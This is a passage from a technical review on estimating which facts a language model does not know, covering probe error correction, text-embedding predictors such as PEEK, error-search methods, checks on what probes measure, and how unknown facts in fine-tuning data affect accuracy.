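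This method makes a small, unusually weak topic look more ordinary, which is a problem for a map of weak areas. In the example, 80% became 49%. Fogliato and colleagues found that text describing the topic barely improved the regression's predictions, while knowing which model had answered, and how confidently, helped most. So the regression mainly pulled each topic towards the model's overall average and did little to keep weak topics distinct. A topic's average probe score might be a better predictor, since it reflects how the model handles those particular facts.

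*DIAG* (2026), a method for choosing mathematics questions to train on, uses a simpler formula that pulls every topic's estimate towards the overall rate. This is a reasonable way to avoid overreacting to a few early results, but it most strongly affects the topics with the fewest observations, which may well include the obscure ones that a map is meant to show.

### Correcting for the probe's errors

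A probe can score every fact in a topic, which eliminates sampling error but adds errors of its own. Suppose the probe flags a fact as Unknown if its score is above some cut-off. The probe's sensitivity is the share of Unknown facts that it flags, and its specificity is the share of all other facts that it leaves unflagged.

Take a topic of 1,000 facts, 300 of them Unknown, and a probe with a sensitivity and specificity of 80%. It flags 240 of the Unknown facts and wrongly flags 140 of the other 700. That makes 38% of the topic, although the true rate is 30%. In general, if θ is the true rate, the flagged share is

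p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ)(1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For this topic, the corrected rate is (0.38 − 0.20) / 0.60, or 30%. Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that grade answers.

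Suppose a second topic also has 30% Unknown facts, but the probe's specificity there is 70%. The probe flags 240 Unknown facts and 210 others, or 45% of the topic. A researcher who assumes 80% specificity calculates (0.45 − 0.20) / 0.60, which is about 42%. The second topic then looks 12 points weaker than the first, although the model knows both equally well. Using the correct specificity gives (0.45 − 0.30) / 0.50, which is 30%. Researchers therefore have to measure sensitivity and specificity on labelled facts from the same topic.

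Differences this large do occur. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured how well language models grade other models' answers, using J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one. When Mistral Large graded Gemma 3 12B's answers, J was 0.40 in mathematics but only 0.09 in biology. J also varied between the models being graded. In biology, Gemma 3 was about 5 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but a correction that assumed the grader had the same sensitivity and specificity for both models estimated that it was 33 points less accurate.

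The same formula applies to probes as to graders, and probes also vary from task to task. *Grounding Probes* (2026) uses hidden states to detect answers that their source text doesn't support. Its predicted error rates differed from the actual rates by as much as 12 points on individual tasks.

J is also the denominator of the correction, so a weak probe magnifies errors. An error of one point in the flagged share becomes 1.7 points in the corrected rate when J is 0.6, and ten points when J is 0.1. The corrected rate can even be impossible. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports that three of four corrected rates for one film catalogue were negative, because specificity was estimated from only three labels.

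Calibrating each topic separately raises an awkward question. If a researcher has already labelled 100 random facts from a topic, those labels give an estimate without any probe. For a large topic with 30% Unknown facts and a probe with 80% sensitivity and specificity, the 95% intervals are roughly these:

| What the researcher does with the 100 labels | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Average them and ignore the probe | ±9 points |
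| Use them for the Rogan–Gladen correction | ±13 points |
| Use them for PPI++ | ±7 points |

The correction does worse than ignoring the probe, because it has to estimate sensitivity from about 30 facts and specificity from about 70. PPI++, a version of a method called prediction-powered inference, starts with the labels and adjusts them:

estimate = y + λ(p − p′)

Here y is the Unknown share among the labelled facts, p is the share of the whole topic that the probe flags, and p′ is the share of the labelled facts that it flags. Suppose 33 of the 100 labelled facts are Unknown and the probe flags 41 of the 100, but only 38% of the whole topic. The sample then probably contains slightly too many Unknown facts. The best value of λ in this example is about 0.53, so the estimate falls from 33% to 31.4%. For a useless probe, the best λ is close to zero and the estimate stays at 33%. Fiedler found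 PPI++ the most reliable of the methods he compared, though in biology it still exaggerated the difference between the models.

In this example, 100 labels with the probe are as useful as about 147 without it, which is a modest gain. A probe saves much more labour on topics with no labels, but there the researcher has to use sensitivity and specificity measured on other topics and can't check whether they apply. A map should mark these estimates clearly, because they could be off by ten points or more with no sign of error.

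### PEEK

Some models don't expose their hidden states, and running a very large model on millions of facts is expensive even when they are available. In *Efficient Knowledge Probing of Large Language Models by Adapting Pre-trained Embeddings*, Sharma, Jin and colleagues (2025) propose PEEK (Proxy Embeddings to Estimate Knowledge), which predicts what a model knows from the text of the facts alone. KEEN needs one pass through the model per entity, but PEEK needs none once it has been through training. (Other estimators predict whether a model knows a fact from its neighbours in a knowledge graph.)

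PEEK uses a separate embedding model, which turns a sentence into a vector so that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. The researchers ask the target model about a sample of facts, label each as known or unknown, and train a linear layer to predict the labels from the vectors. Scoring a new fact then takes one pass through the embedding model.

The main test used true facts from two knowledge graphs, DBP100k (about 700,000 facts) and YAGO310 (about 1.1 million). Sharma and colleagues sampled 0.1% of each and wrote the facts as statements, such as "Canada is the birth place of Norman Jewison". For each statement, they randomly chose whether to ask the target model if it was true or if it was false, and counted the fact as known if the yes-or-no answer was right.

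The table shows the results for Linq, one of the two best embedding models. "Baseline" is the reported accuracy of always guessing the more common label.

| Target model | DBP100k baseline | DBP100k accuracy | AUROC | YAGO310 baseline | YAGO310 accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 73% | 0.65 | 68% | 65% | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67% | 91% | 0.85 | 53% | 69% | 0.83 |
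| GPT-4o | 69% | 88% | 0.82 | 51% | 60% | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o-mini with reasoning | 76% | 91% | 0.87 | 55% | 71% | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o with reasoning | 83% | 92% | 0.89 | 60% | 70% | 0.78 |

The headline accuracy of about 90% comes from the GPT models on DBP100k, where guessing already gives 67% to 83%. Even that gain is doubtful, because for GPT-4o-mini three other embedding models all have an accuracy of exactly 90.42%, although their AUROCs range from 0.72 to 0.82. This would happen if all three gave every fact the same label, in which case the true baseline would also be about 90%. AUROC is a safer guide because it doesn't depend on how common each label is, and by that measure PEEK ranks facts usefully for the GPT models on DBP100k.

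YAGO310 is harder. PEEK beats the baseline there by 9 to 17 points for the GPT models and falls below it for Llama-3.1-8B. This may be partly because 45% of the entities in the DBP100k test set also appeared in training, compared with 9% for YAGO310. If so, the YAGO310 results are the better guide for a map, which has to cover mostly new entities.

The test sets were also small, with 347 entities for DBP100k and 230 for YAGO310. The percentages for the GPT models are consistent with test sets of 177 and 121 facts. An accuracy of 90% on 177 facts has a margin of error of about four points, and 60% on 121 facts has one of about nine. These margins are too wide to rank the embedding models with much confidence.

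On Llama-3.3-70B, PEEK failed, with AUROCs around 0.5 on both datasets. Sharma and colleagues point out that this model judged only 51% to 52% of the true facts correctly, so predicting its answers was like predicting coin tosses. If the model always said "yes", the result would be the same, because each label would then depend only on the random wording, which the embedding model is never given. But a probe on the hidden states of the smaller Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUROC of 0.67 on DBP100k, so the labels may not have been pure noise. Either way, the failure is stronger evidence against labels from a single yes-or-no question than against text embeddings.

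Results are more encouraging with better labels. PEEK with Linq used *FActScore*'s labels for claims in biographies written by five older models, and it distinguished supported from unsupported claims with AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.89.

How much compute PEEK saves depends on the target model. Linq is built on Mistral 7B, so embedding a fact takes about as much compute as running it through an 8-billion-parameter model, and an ordinary probe of a model that size would take no more. PEEK makes more sense for closed or very large models, especially since researchers can store the vectors and reuse them for each new model.

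### Searching for errors

A random sample of a huge knowledge base spends many questions on facts the model knows. Song, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, use each error to decide where to look next. Their method, stochastic error ascent (SEA), needs only the model's answers. It searched 28.8 million Wikipedia paragraphs as follows:

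1. Start with 40 paragraphs spread over 13 Wikipedia categories.
2. Have GPT-4o write 25 multiple-choice questions on each paragraph, and ask the target model to answer them without seeing the text.
3. Keep every paragraph on which the model gets more than half the questions wrong. These are the source errors.
4. Find the 50 paragraphs most similar to each source error, comparing embeddings of article summaries first and then of individual paragraphs. Pick 40 of the results at random for the next round.
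5. Drop a source error if the paragraphs it has led to have an average error rate below 50%.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

Twenty rounds use 20,000 questions to cover 800 paragraphs, less than 0.003% of the total. The cost was about $29 for GPT-4o-mini, $41 for GPT-4o and $77 for DeepSeek-R1, which writes long chains of reasoning before answering. Writing the questions accounted for around $30 each time.

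Song and colleagues compared SEA with two other automated methods. One of them, AutoBencher, also builds difficult tests from Wikipedia pages, but it starts from a given topic. On about 2,000 questions from each method, the target models got an average of 38% wrong with SEA and 30% with AutoBencher. SEA therefore found 26.7% more errors, at a ninth of the cost per error. If the 38% average held for GPT-4o over a full run, each error would cost about half a cent to find.

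The other baseline, Automated Capability Discovery, has a language model invent tasks without a knowledge base. SEA found 40.7 times as many errors at 1/599 of the cost per error. These ratios are less meaningful than they look because an error for SEA is a paragraph with mostly wrong answers, while an error for the baseline is a failed task.

Song and colleagues also provide better evidence that the steering works. When they replaced the retrieved paragraphs with random ones in a test on four models, the overall error rate barely rose from round to round, whereas with SEA it climbed steeply before levelling off.

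The topics the search reaches depend partly on where it starts. When it started from the 13 categories, GPT-4o's errors were concentrated in culture and the arts. When it started from random paragraphs, the main topics across six models were largely sports, along with music, transport projects and Russian localities. An area that SEA never reaches should therefore be left blank on the map, because the lack of recorded errors there doesn't mean the model knows the area well.

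A search for errors also tends to find bad questions, since a correct answer is marked wrong when the answer key is wrong. Five students checked 1,000 questions against the source paragraphs and accepted all of them. But when Song and colleagues gave GPT-4o the relevant text for 1,000 questions it had missed, it answered only 28.6% correctly, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. They conclude that the model relied on what it had learned in training instead of the text. Unclear questions or wrong keys seem at least as plausible an explanation, and checking some of the errors by hand before training on them would be wise.

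Song and colleagues also tried to extend the search by training BERT, a small language model, to predict from a paragraph's text whether GPT-4o would fail on it. Its predictions were correct for only 66% to 68% of test paragraphs. Like PEEK, this method uses text alone, but its task was harder in one respect because SEA had selected all the paragraphs for their resemblance to earlier errors, so they differed less from one another.

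### Topic rates from a search

SEA selected questions that were expected to produce errors, so its 38% error rate does not estimate how often the models fail on Wikipedia facts. Asking more questions selected this way would not remove the bias.

Suppose a topic has 10,000 facts. The model doesn't know 70% of the 2,000 facts about recordings and 20% of the other 8,000, so the true Unknown share is 30%. A search soon finds the facts about recordings and takes 80% of its sample from them. The Unknown share in the sample is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 60%, twice the true share.

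Weighting fixes this if the researcher knows how likely each fact was to enter the sample. Each recording was four times as likely to be chosen as in a uniform sample, so it gets a weight of 1/4. Each of the other facts was a quarter as likely, so it gets a weight of 4. The weighted rate is 0.8 × 0.7 × 1/4 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 4 = 0.14 + 0.16, which is 30%.

Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, use an exact version for samples that never draw the same item twice. For the item drawn at step m, out of M draws from a pool of N, the weight is

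v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1)

Here q is the probability of drawing that item at that step. When the pool is much larger than the sample, v is close to 1/(Nq), the weight in the example. The average of the weighted errors is then an unbiased estimate for the whole pool.

This correction can't fix SEA's existing results. In each round, SEA takes the 50 paragraphs nearest to each source error, so nearly every other paragraph has no chance of selection, and weighting can't account for facts that could never be sampled. To estimate an error rate, a search has to give every fact some chance of selection.

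If that condition is met, sampling likely errors more often can give a more accurate estimate than uniform sampling. Berrada and colleagues used a language model that needed little compute to predict where a target model would have high loss, and sampled those items more often. On text classification tasks, this typically reduced the error of the estimate by 25% to 50% for the same number of labels. The method did poorly on one dataset because many of its labels were wrong, which is another reason to check the answer keys.

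For a knowledge map, the probe could replace the cheap model. A researcher could choose half the facts uniformly at random and half in proportion to their probe scores. Every fact would then be at least half as likely to be chosen as under uniform sampling, so no weight would be much above 2 and no single fact could dominate the estimate. Errors that SEA finds can still go on the map as individual weak points, as long as they are not counted in the topic's error rate.

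## Testing what a probe's score measures

A probe can predict errors well without detecting anything about the model's knowledge. Suppose half the questions in a test set are about science and half are about history, and the model gets 20% of the science questions and 80% of the history questions wrong. A classifier that only recognises the subject, and gives every history question the same high score and every science question the same low score, has an AUROC of 0.80. In 64% of the pairs of one wrong and one correct answer, the wrong answer is about history and the correct one is about science, so the classifier scores the wrong answer higher. Another 32% of pairs are about the same subject and therefore tie, which counts as half. Within either subject, all questions get the same score, so the classifier's AUROC is 0.5.

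A high AUROC has three possible explanations. The probe may detect whether the model can recall the answer. It may detect the subject or difficulty of the question, which a person could judge from the wording without running the model. Or it may rely on a quirk of one dataset. For instance, if a dataset accepts only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, the correct answer "mathematics" counts as an error. A probe trained on such labels can learn that answers to questions about people's fields are usually marked wrong.

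A probe that only recognised a question's subject would still produce the right average scores for science and history, because it learned those averages from labelled questions. It would have no basis for scoring topics without labels, where a probe saves the most work.

To check whether a probe detects more than a question's subject and difficulty, researchers can train a second classifier on the text of the questions and compare its performance with the probe's. A stricter test changes the model's knowledge while keeping the text the same. The KEEN probe partly passed such a test. Its scores for entities rose after the model was trained on paragraphs about them, but did not fall for other entities on which the model had become less accurate. To check whether a probe relies on quirks of one dataset, researchers can test it on different data about the same kind of facts.

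### Classifiers that read only the question

*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) measured how well question text alone predicts errors. The study turned each question into a vector with sBERT, a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters, and trained a classifier on these vectors to predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly. sBERT is too small to store many facts and has no access to Llama's hidden states, but the classifier's AUROC was still between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets.

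The highest figure was for ParaRel, a factual recall dataset on which Llama's accuracy is very high in some domains and very low in others. Seo and colleagues then split the data again so that no domain appeared in both the training and test sets. For Mintaka, another question set, they also removed questions with only two possible answers, which a model can often get right by guessing.

| Dataset and split | Question text | Hidden states | One-word confidence |
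|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, original | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| ParaRel, new domains | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Mintaka, original | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Mintaka, new domains, no two-way questions | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

On the original ParaRel split, the probe on hidden states scored only six points higher than a classifier trained on the text. Both scored much lower on new domains, but the gap grew to 13 points. Much of the probe's original 0.89 therefore seems to come from recognising the domain, though the hidden states do contain information that the text classifier missed.

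Seo and colleagues estimate how much the probe learns about the model itself by subtracting the text classifier's AUROC from the probe's. This difference is probably an underestimate. A classifier can recognize an obscure subject from the question's text, and the model is also less likely to know the answer because the subject is obscure. A probe that detected the model's ignorance directly would therefore agree with the text classifier on many such questions, and the subtraction would attribute their shared performance entirely to the text.

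The score in the last column of the table is a strong baseline for mapping. Seo and colleagues told the model to answer in one word and averaged its highest probabilities for the first token of the answer. This takes one pass through the model and produces a single number, yet it beat the hidden-state probe on new domains in both datasets. It also did so for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Their probe was a three-layer neural network, and they did not test whether a linear probe would have transferred better.

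In *FACTCHECKMATE*, Alnuhait, Kirtane and colleagues (2024) concluded instead that their classifier does not depend on how difficult the question is. They averaged the hidden states of a question's tokens at one layer and trained a small neural network to predict from them whether the model's answer would match the reference. They used equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. For Llama-2-7B on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, the classifier was 72.9% accurate. Accuracy fell to 52.3% when they replaced the hidden states with word embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer.

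The two results don't really conflict, because the setups differ. An average of word embeddings ignores word order and doesn't combine the words into a meaning, whereas sBERT is trained to give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings. MedMCQA covers only medicine, so its subject matter varies much less than ParaRel's. Alnuhait and colleagues also tested on only about 300 questions, which gives a margin of error of nearly six points.

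Their control shows that averaged word embeddings contain little information about errors on one medical dataset, but a better text encoder might still predict errors on the same questions. PEEK's text embeddings ranked facts well for some models and datasets and poorly for others, and Sharma and colleagues leave open why certain embeddings work better.

The control would have been more informative on MMLU, where the hidden-state classifier for Llama-2-7B was 91.9% accurate, and still 91.7% accurate without access to the last three tokens of the question. Alnuhait and colleagues turned these multiple-choice questions into open ones, apparently by removing the options. A question that begins "Which of the following" may then be impossible to answer but very easy for the classifier to recognise. When they trained one classifier on three datasets together, it was only 69.1% accurate on MMLU,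 so the higher figure may well depend on something peculiar to MMLU.

### What hidden states add once there is an answer

Before the model answers, the question text is a fair baseline for a probe. After the model answers, a detector can also use the answer, its token probabilities and how well repeated answers agree. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) tested whether hidden states still help when a detector already has all of these.

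The study used two cybersecurity tasks, one open-ended and one multiple-choice. In the open-ended task, Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B read the name and description of an attack technique or software weakness and had to give its official identifier. An answer counted as an error if it contained an identifier missing from the catalogue, so a real identifier for the wrong weakness counted as correct.

The baseline combined five kinds of information:

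- which identifier or option the model chose
- the length and format of the answer
- its wording
- token probabilities and agreement among repeated answers
- the text of the prompt

Li and colleagues trained a logistic regression on each of the five kinds and another to combine their scores. They then added a sixth score, from a linear probe on hidden states 70% of the way through the model, and compared AUROCs on the same test data.

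| Model and task | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, open-ended | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Llama, open-ended | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen, multiple-choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Llama, multiple-choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

All four gains are statistically distinguishable from zero. The headline figures are about 0.004 for the open-ended task and 0.039 for multiple choice. The 0.039 is Llama's gain over a baseline that includes the model's full response, which often explains its choice, instead of only the selected option.

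The open-ended gains look negligible partly because the baseline had little room for improvement. Qwen's baseline of 0.989 could rise by at most 0.011. Hidden states closed 14% of the gap to a perfect score for both models on the open-ended task, and 16% to 24% on multiple choice. By this measure, the tasks differ much less than the raw gains suggest.

This study has limited bearing on maps, which need scores before the model has answered. Four of the baseline's five parts depend on the answer, so only the prompt text and the probabilities for the first token are available at that point. For Qwen, the prompt text alone had an AUROC of 0.65 on the open-ended task and 0.58 on multiple choice. The probe scored 0.83 on multiple choice, but Li and colleagues took its hidden states from the answer, so the comparison isn't fair. A direct test would add hidden states from the end of the question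 to a baseline of question text, popularity and one-word confidence.

The results support using probes to save computation. On Qwen's multiple-choice questions, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.829 without repeated sampling, almost the same as the 0.826 that token probabilities and agreement among repeated answers reached by themselves.

### Memorised labels and control tasks

In Li and colleagues' open-ended task, the identifier in the answer was enough to predict Qwen's errors with an AUROC of 0.983. The same identifiers could appear in both training and test data, so a classifier could do well by memorising which ones were fake. In a variant that scored different identifiers in training and test, AUROC fell from 0.989 to 0.809 for the baseline and from 0.944 to 0.832 for hidden states alone, while the gain from adding hidden states to the baseline rose to 0.029. The researchers also labelled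 answers differently in this variant, so the comparison is only approximate, but memorisation is a likely reason for the higher scores in the original task.

A control task measures how well a probe could score by memorising. Hewitt and Liang introduced the method in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) for probes that predict grammatical properties of words. They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. These labels have no connection to grammar, so a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

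To adapt this to factual questions, a researcher could toss a coin for each entity and give every question about it the same random label. The probe would train on some questions about each entity and be tested on the rest. If its accuracy is 80% with the real labels and 75% with the random ones, its selectivity is only five points, and its accuracy may come mostly from recognising names. Accuracies of 70% and 52% would be much more convincing, despite the lower score on the real labels, because the selectivity is 18 points.

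A linear probe can memorise its training labels. When each hidden state has 4,096 numbers, some set of weights will almost always fit the right-or-wrong labels for 2,000 training questions, even if the labels are random. High accuracy on the training questions is therefore not evidence that the probe will work on new ones. Penalising large weights helps to limit memorisation.

Control tasks don't show whether a probe detects knowledge or difficulty, because a highly selective probe could still depend on how obscure a question sounds. If the training and test sets share no entities, memorising names no longer helps, and accuracy on the control task falls to about 50%. For most maps, separating the entities is a simpler precaution than running a control task.

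### Transfer to other datasets

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known evidence that probes transfer poorly. According to the summary in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025), hidden states contain signals of factual accuracy, but these don't carry over well between datasets that test different tasks. Li and colleagues say the probes in the 2024 study generalised little better than a baseline using the model's output probabilities.

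Alnuhait and colleagues found that a classifier trained on general-knowledge questions and MMLU was only 58.8% accurate on MedMCQA. Adding MedMCQA to the training data raised its accuracy to only 59.3%, although a classifier trained on MedMCQA alone reached 72.9%. The low accuracy therefore can't be due only to unfamiliar questions. The features that predict errors may differ so much between the datasets that one small classifier can't use them all.

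Their classifiers also failed on a different language model, with accuracy between 47% and 52%. This failure is less informative about knowledge, because two models can store the same fact but represent it in completely different ways in their hidden states. There is therefore no reason to expect a probe's weights to work on another model.

A good detector of missing facts could reasonably fail on school mathematics problems, because they require calculation, while naming a film's director requires recall. Failure to transfer between such different tasks therefore doesn't prove that a probe relies on quirks. To be useful for a map, a probe needs to work on new topics that also require recall. The AUROC of 0.70 on ParaRel's new domains shows that some of the signal transfers.

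Servedio and colleagues changed how realistic the false statements were. They first reproduced a 2023 experiment by Azaria and Mitchell, who trained a small neural network to separate true statements from false ones using a model's hidden states. Azaria and Mitchell made most of the false statements by randomly replacing part of a true one, which produced absurd claims, such as that zebras fly. For Llama 2 7B, a probe tested on topics it had not trained on was about 83% accurate.

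Servedio and colleagues then made the false statements more plausible. They filled the same templates with every possible value, such as every country for a statement about a city, and calculated the model's perplexity on each sentence. They kept a fact only if its true version was among the 10% of sentences with the lowest perplexity, since otherwise the model might not know it. They sampled the false version from wrong sentences whose perplexity was less than 10% above that of the true one. The probe's accuracy fell to 77%, a fairly modest drop given that the false sentences were often at least as likely as the true ones.

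Their last test used answers written by the model. They asked each TriviaQA question ten times, had GPT-4o mini grade the answers, and kept only questions with about as many right answers as wrong ones. On these answers, the probe for Llama 2 was just 56% to 59% accurate, depending on the layer.

That result is poor for detecting false answers in a conversation, but it matters much less for a map. Every question in this test had an error rate near 50%, so a probe that detected only how well the model knows each question would do no better than guessing. A map has to distinguish these questions from ones the model nearly always gets right or wrong, and the test excluded those.

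Hidden states can still help separate right from wrong answers to the same question. The *Inside-Out* probe did this after training on such pairs. Servedio and colleagues also tested only two older models, Llama 2 7B and OPT-6.7B, so newer ones may do better.

### Errors that resemble recall

A model asked for Barack Obama's birthplace might answer "Chicago", where he began his political career. The answer is wrong, but it draws on a learned association between Obama and the city. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states show whether a model is drawing on stored associations, not whether its answer is true. If so, probes should miss errors like this one but detect guesses about people the model has learned nothing about.

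To test this, they gave Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 incomplete statements based on Wikidata triplets. For each wrong answer, they blocked the attention that carries information from the subject's name to later tokens and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the original probabilities P and the new ones Q:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

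The divergence is 0 if the blocking has no effect and ln 2, or about 0.69, if P and Q share no possible tokens. Cheang and colleagues called an error "associated" if its divergence was above the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors.

They then trained detectors to separate correct answers from one type of error at a time. They trained each detector on 2,000 examples, tested it on 400, and averaged the AUROCs over five random splits.

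| Information used | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states of the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Hidden state of the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

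Every method detected unassociated errors well and associated ones badly. Page views alone detected Llama's unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.87, only 0.06 below the best probe. This fits the earlier evidence that popularity is a much stronger baseline when the metric, like AUROC, accounts for its extreme skew.

Part of the contrast follows from how Cheang and colleagues defined the two types. They classed errors as associated if the subject's name influenced them as strongly as it influences correct answers, then found that these errors resembled correct answers internally. They acknowledge this for the attention results but note that measurements they did not use to define the types show the same pattern. At layer 25 of Llama, for example, the last-token hidden states of unassociated errors had an average cosine similarity to one another of about 0.5, compared with about 0.2 for associated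 errors and for correct answers.

*Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025), which appeared five months before Cheang and colleagues' paper, seems to contradict this. It reports that linear directions in the hidden states separate facts a model is about to recall correctly from those it is about to get wrong, and that the separation is robust to changes in the context. Both findings could be true. Since 84% of Llama's errors in Cheang and colleagues' data were unassociated, a probe that detected only those would still look accurate on errors as a whole.

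Associated errors occur mostly on questions about famous subjects. In the group with the most page views, Llama answered 52% of the questions correctly, made associated errors on 14%, and made unassociated errors on 34%. In the least viewed group, 1% of its answers were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors.

A probe can get the average error rate right without recognising individual associated errors. Among famous subjects, 14 of every 66 answers that look like recall are wrong, so a well-calibrated probe could learn to give such answers a 21% chance of error. The map would be inaccurate where this share differs between topics. Suppose the model confuses politicians' birthplaces with the cities where they worked, but rarely confuses chemical elements. The probe might give both topics the same 21%, which would understate the risk of error for politicians and overstate it for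 elements.

Semantic entropy can miss these errors too, because the model tends to concentrate its probability on a few related answers. Checking more answers about famous subjects against references therefore makes sense, even if the probe gives them low scores.

The distinction also affects attempts to teach models to abstain. When Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to decline questions that had led to unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions of that type but only 28% of questions that led to associated errors. It also declined 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. When they trained it instead on questions that had led to associated errors, it declined only 33% of new questions of that type.

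### Checks for a map

1. Hold out whole topics, and keep each entity's questions together in either the training or the test set. Measure AUROC within each new topic, then compare predicted and actual error rates across topics. This needs many topics: with only 20, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 0.8.
2. Test a sentence encoder on the question text, log page views and one-word confidence on the same split. If the probe is no better than the best of these, use the simpler method.
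3. Label a random sample from each important topic and compare its error rate with the probe's average prediction.
4. Report results for famous and obscure entities separately, since good performance on obscure ones can hide failures on associated errors.

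## What unknown facts do to a model during fine-tuning

A map that passes these checks can help a developer choose training data. People or other language models write most fine-tuning examples, and the answers often contain facts the developer's model has not stored. Learning such facts can make the model give wrong answers to questions it used to answer correctly. How much accuracy the model loses depends on how long training lasts and, according to newer work, on how closely the new subjects resemble ones it already knows.

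### Varying the share of Unknown facts

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on questions and answers from 12 relations, which they had labelled with SliCK. Every training set had 6,142 examples and the same mix of relations, and the sets differed only in their share of Unknown facts. They trained each model for 50 epochs (passes through the training set), by which time it answered every training question correctly.

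The training and test sets had no subjects or objects in common, so learning a training fact couldn't directly help with a test question. Differences in test accuracy between the fine-tuned models therefore come mostly from facts that PaLM 2-S could recall before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models answered every question, so when one no longer gave a correct answer, it gave a wrong answer instead.

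The model learned Unknown facts much more slowly than Known ones (those in SliCK's other three categories). Accuracy on a separate set of questions used to monitor training peaked after five to ten epochs, when the model had learned most of the Known examples but only a few of the Unknown ones. When half of the training examples were Unknown, ending training at this peak, which is called early stopping, gave a test accuracy of 43.0%, compared with 38.8% after 50 epochs.

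In a training set of fixed size, including more Unknown facts leaves room for fewer Known ones, which could lower accuracy even if Unknown facts do no harm. To check this, Gekhman and colleagues removed the Unknown examples and trained on the rest. With early stopping, accuracy barely changed, so the Unknown examples had been harmless. After 50 epochs, models trained without the Unknown examples were much more accurate than models trained on the full set, and the gap grew with the share of Unknown facts in the full set. Long training on Known facts alone reduced accuracy very little.

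Early stopping is an easy remedy when the aim is to teach a task and the new facts don't matter. It is harder to use when fine-tuning covers many tasks, because each may have a different best stopping point. It also doesn't help a developer who wants the model to learn the new facts, since training would end before it learned them.

### The fitted line

Gekhman and colleagues combined the results from all their training sets and epochs in a linear regression:

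accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the number of Known examples the model has fitted (it now answers them correctly), divided by the size of the whole training set. U is the same fraction for Unknown examples. Accuracy is in percent.

If half the examples are Unknown and the model has fitted all of them, K and U are both 0.5. The line then gives 36.9 + 3.65 − 4.15 = 36.4%. If training instead stops when the model has fitted 90% of the Known half and 10% of the Unknown half, K is 0.45 and U is 0.05, which gives 39.8%.

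The line accounts for 86% of the variance, but it predicts the direction of the effect better than it predicts exact accuracies. The half-Unknown set gave 38.8% after 50 epochs, more than two points above the prediction. A set with only Unknown facts gave 25.8%, almost three points below the prediction for that set. The data also come from successive epochs of the same training runs, so they are less independent than an ordinary regression assumes.

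For questions about seven relations absent from training, the line was 36.2 + 3.2K − 3.0U. Both effects were less than half as large but in the same direction. Learning where unfamiliar places are located can therefore make a model worse at naming who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the model was probably learning to give answers that aren't based on what it knows.

### Choosing among known facts

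Since Unknown facts may be harmful, Gekhman and colleagues tested whether it is best to train only on facts the model recalls every time. They used training sets that each contained a single SliCK category, again with 6,142 examples each, and a natural mix with the same proportions of each category as the full dataset.

| Training facts | All test questions, early stopping | All test questions, 50 epochs | HighlyKnown test questions, 50 epochs | MaybeKnown test questions, 50 epochs |
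|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% | 58.8% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% | 68.2% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% | 55.8% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% | 36.6% |
| Natural mix | 43.5% | 41.8% | 95.5% | 61.7% |

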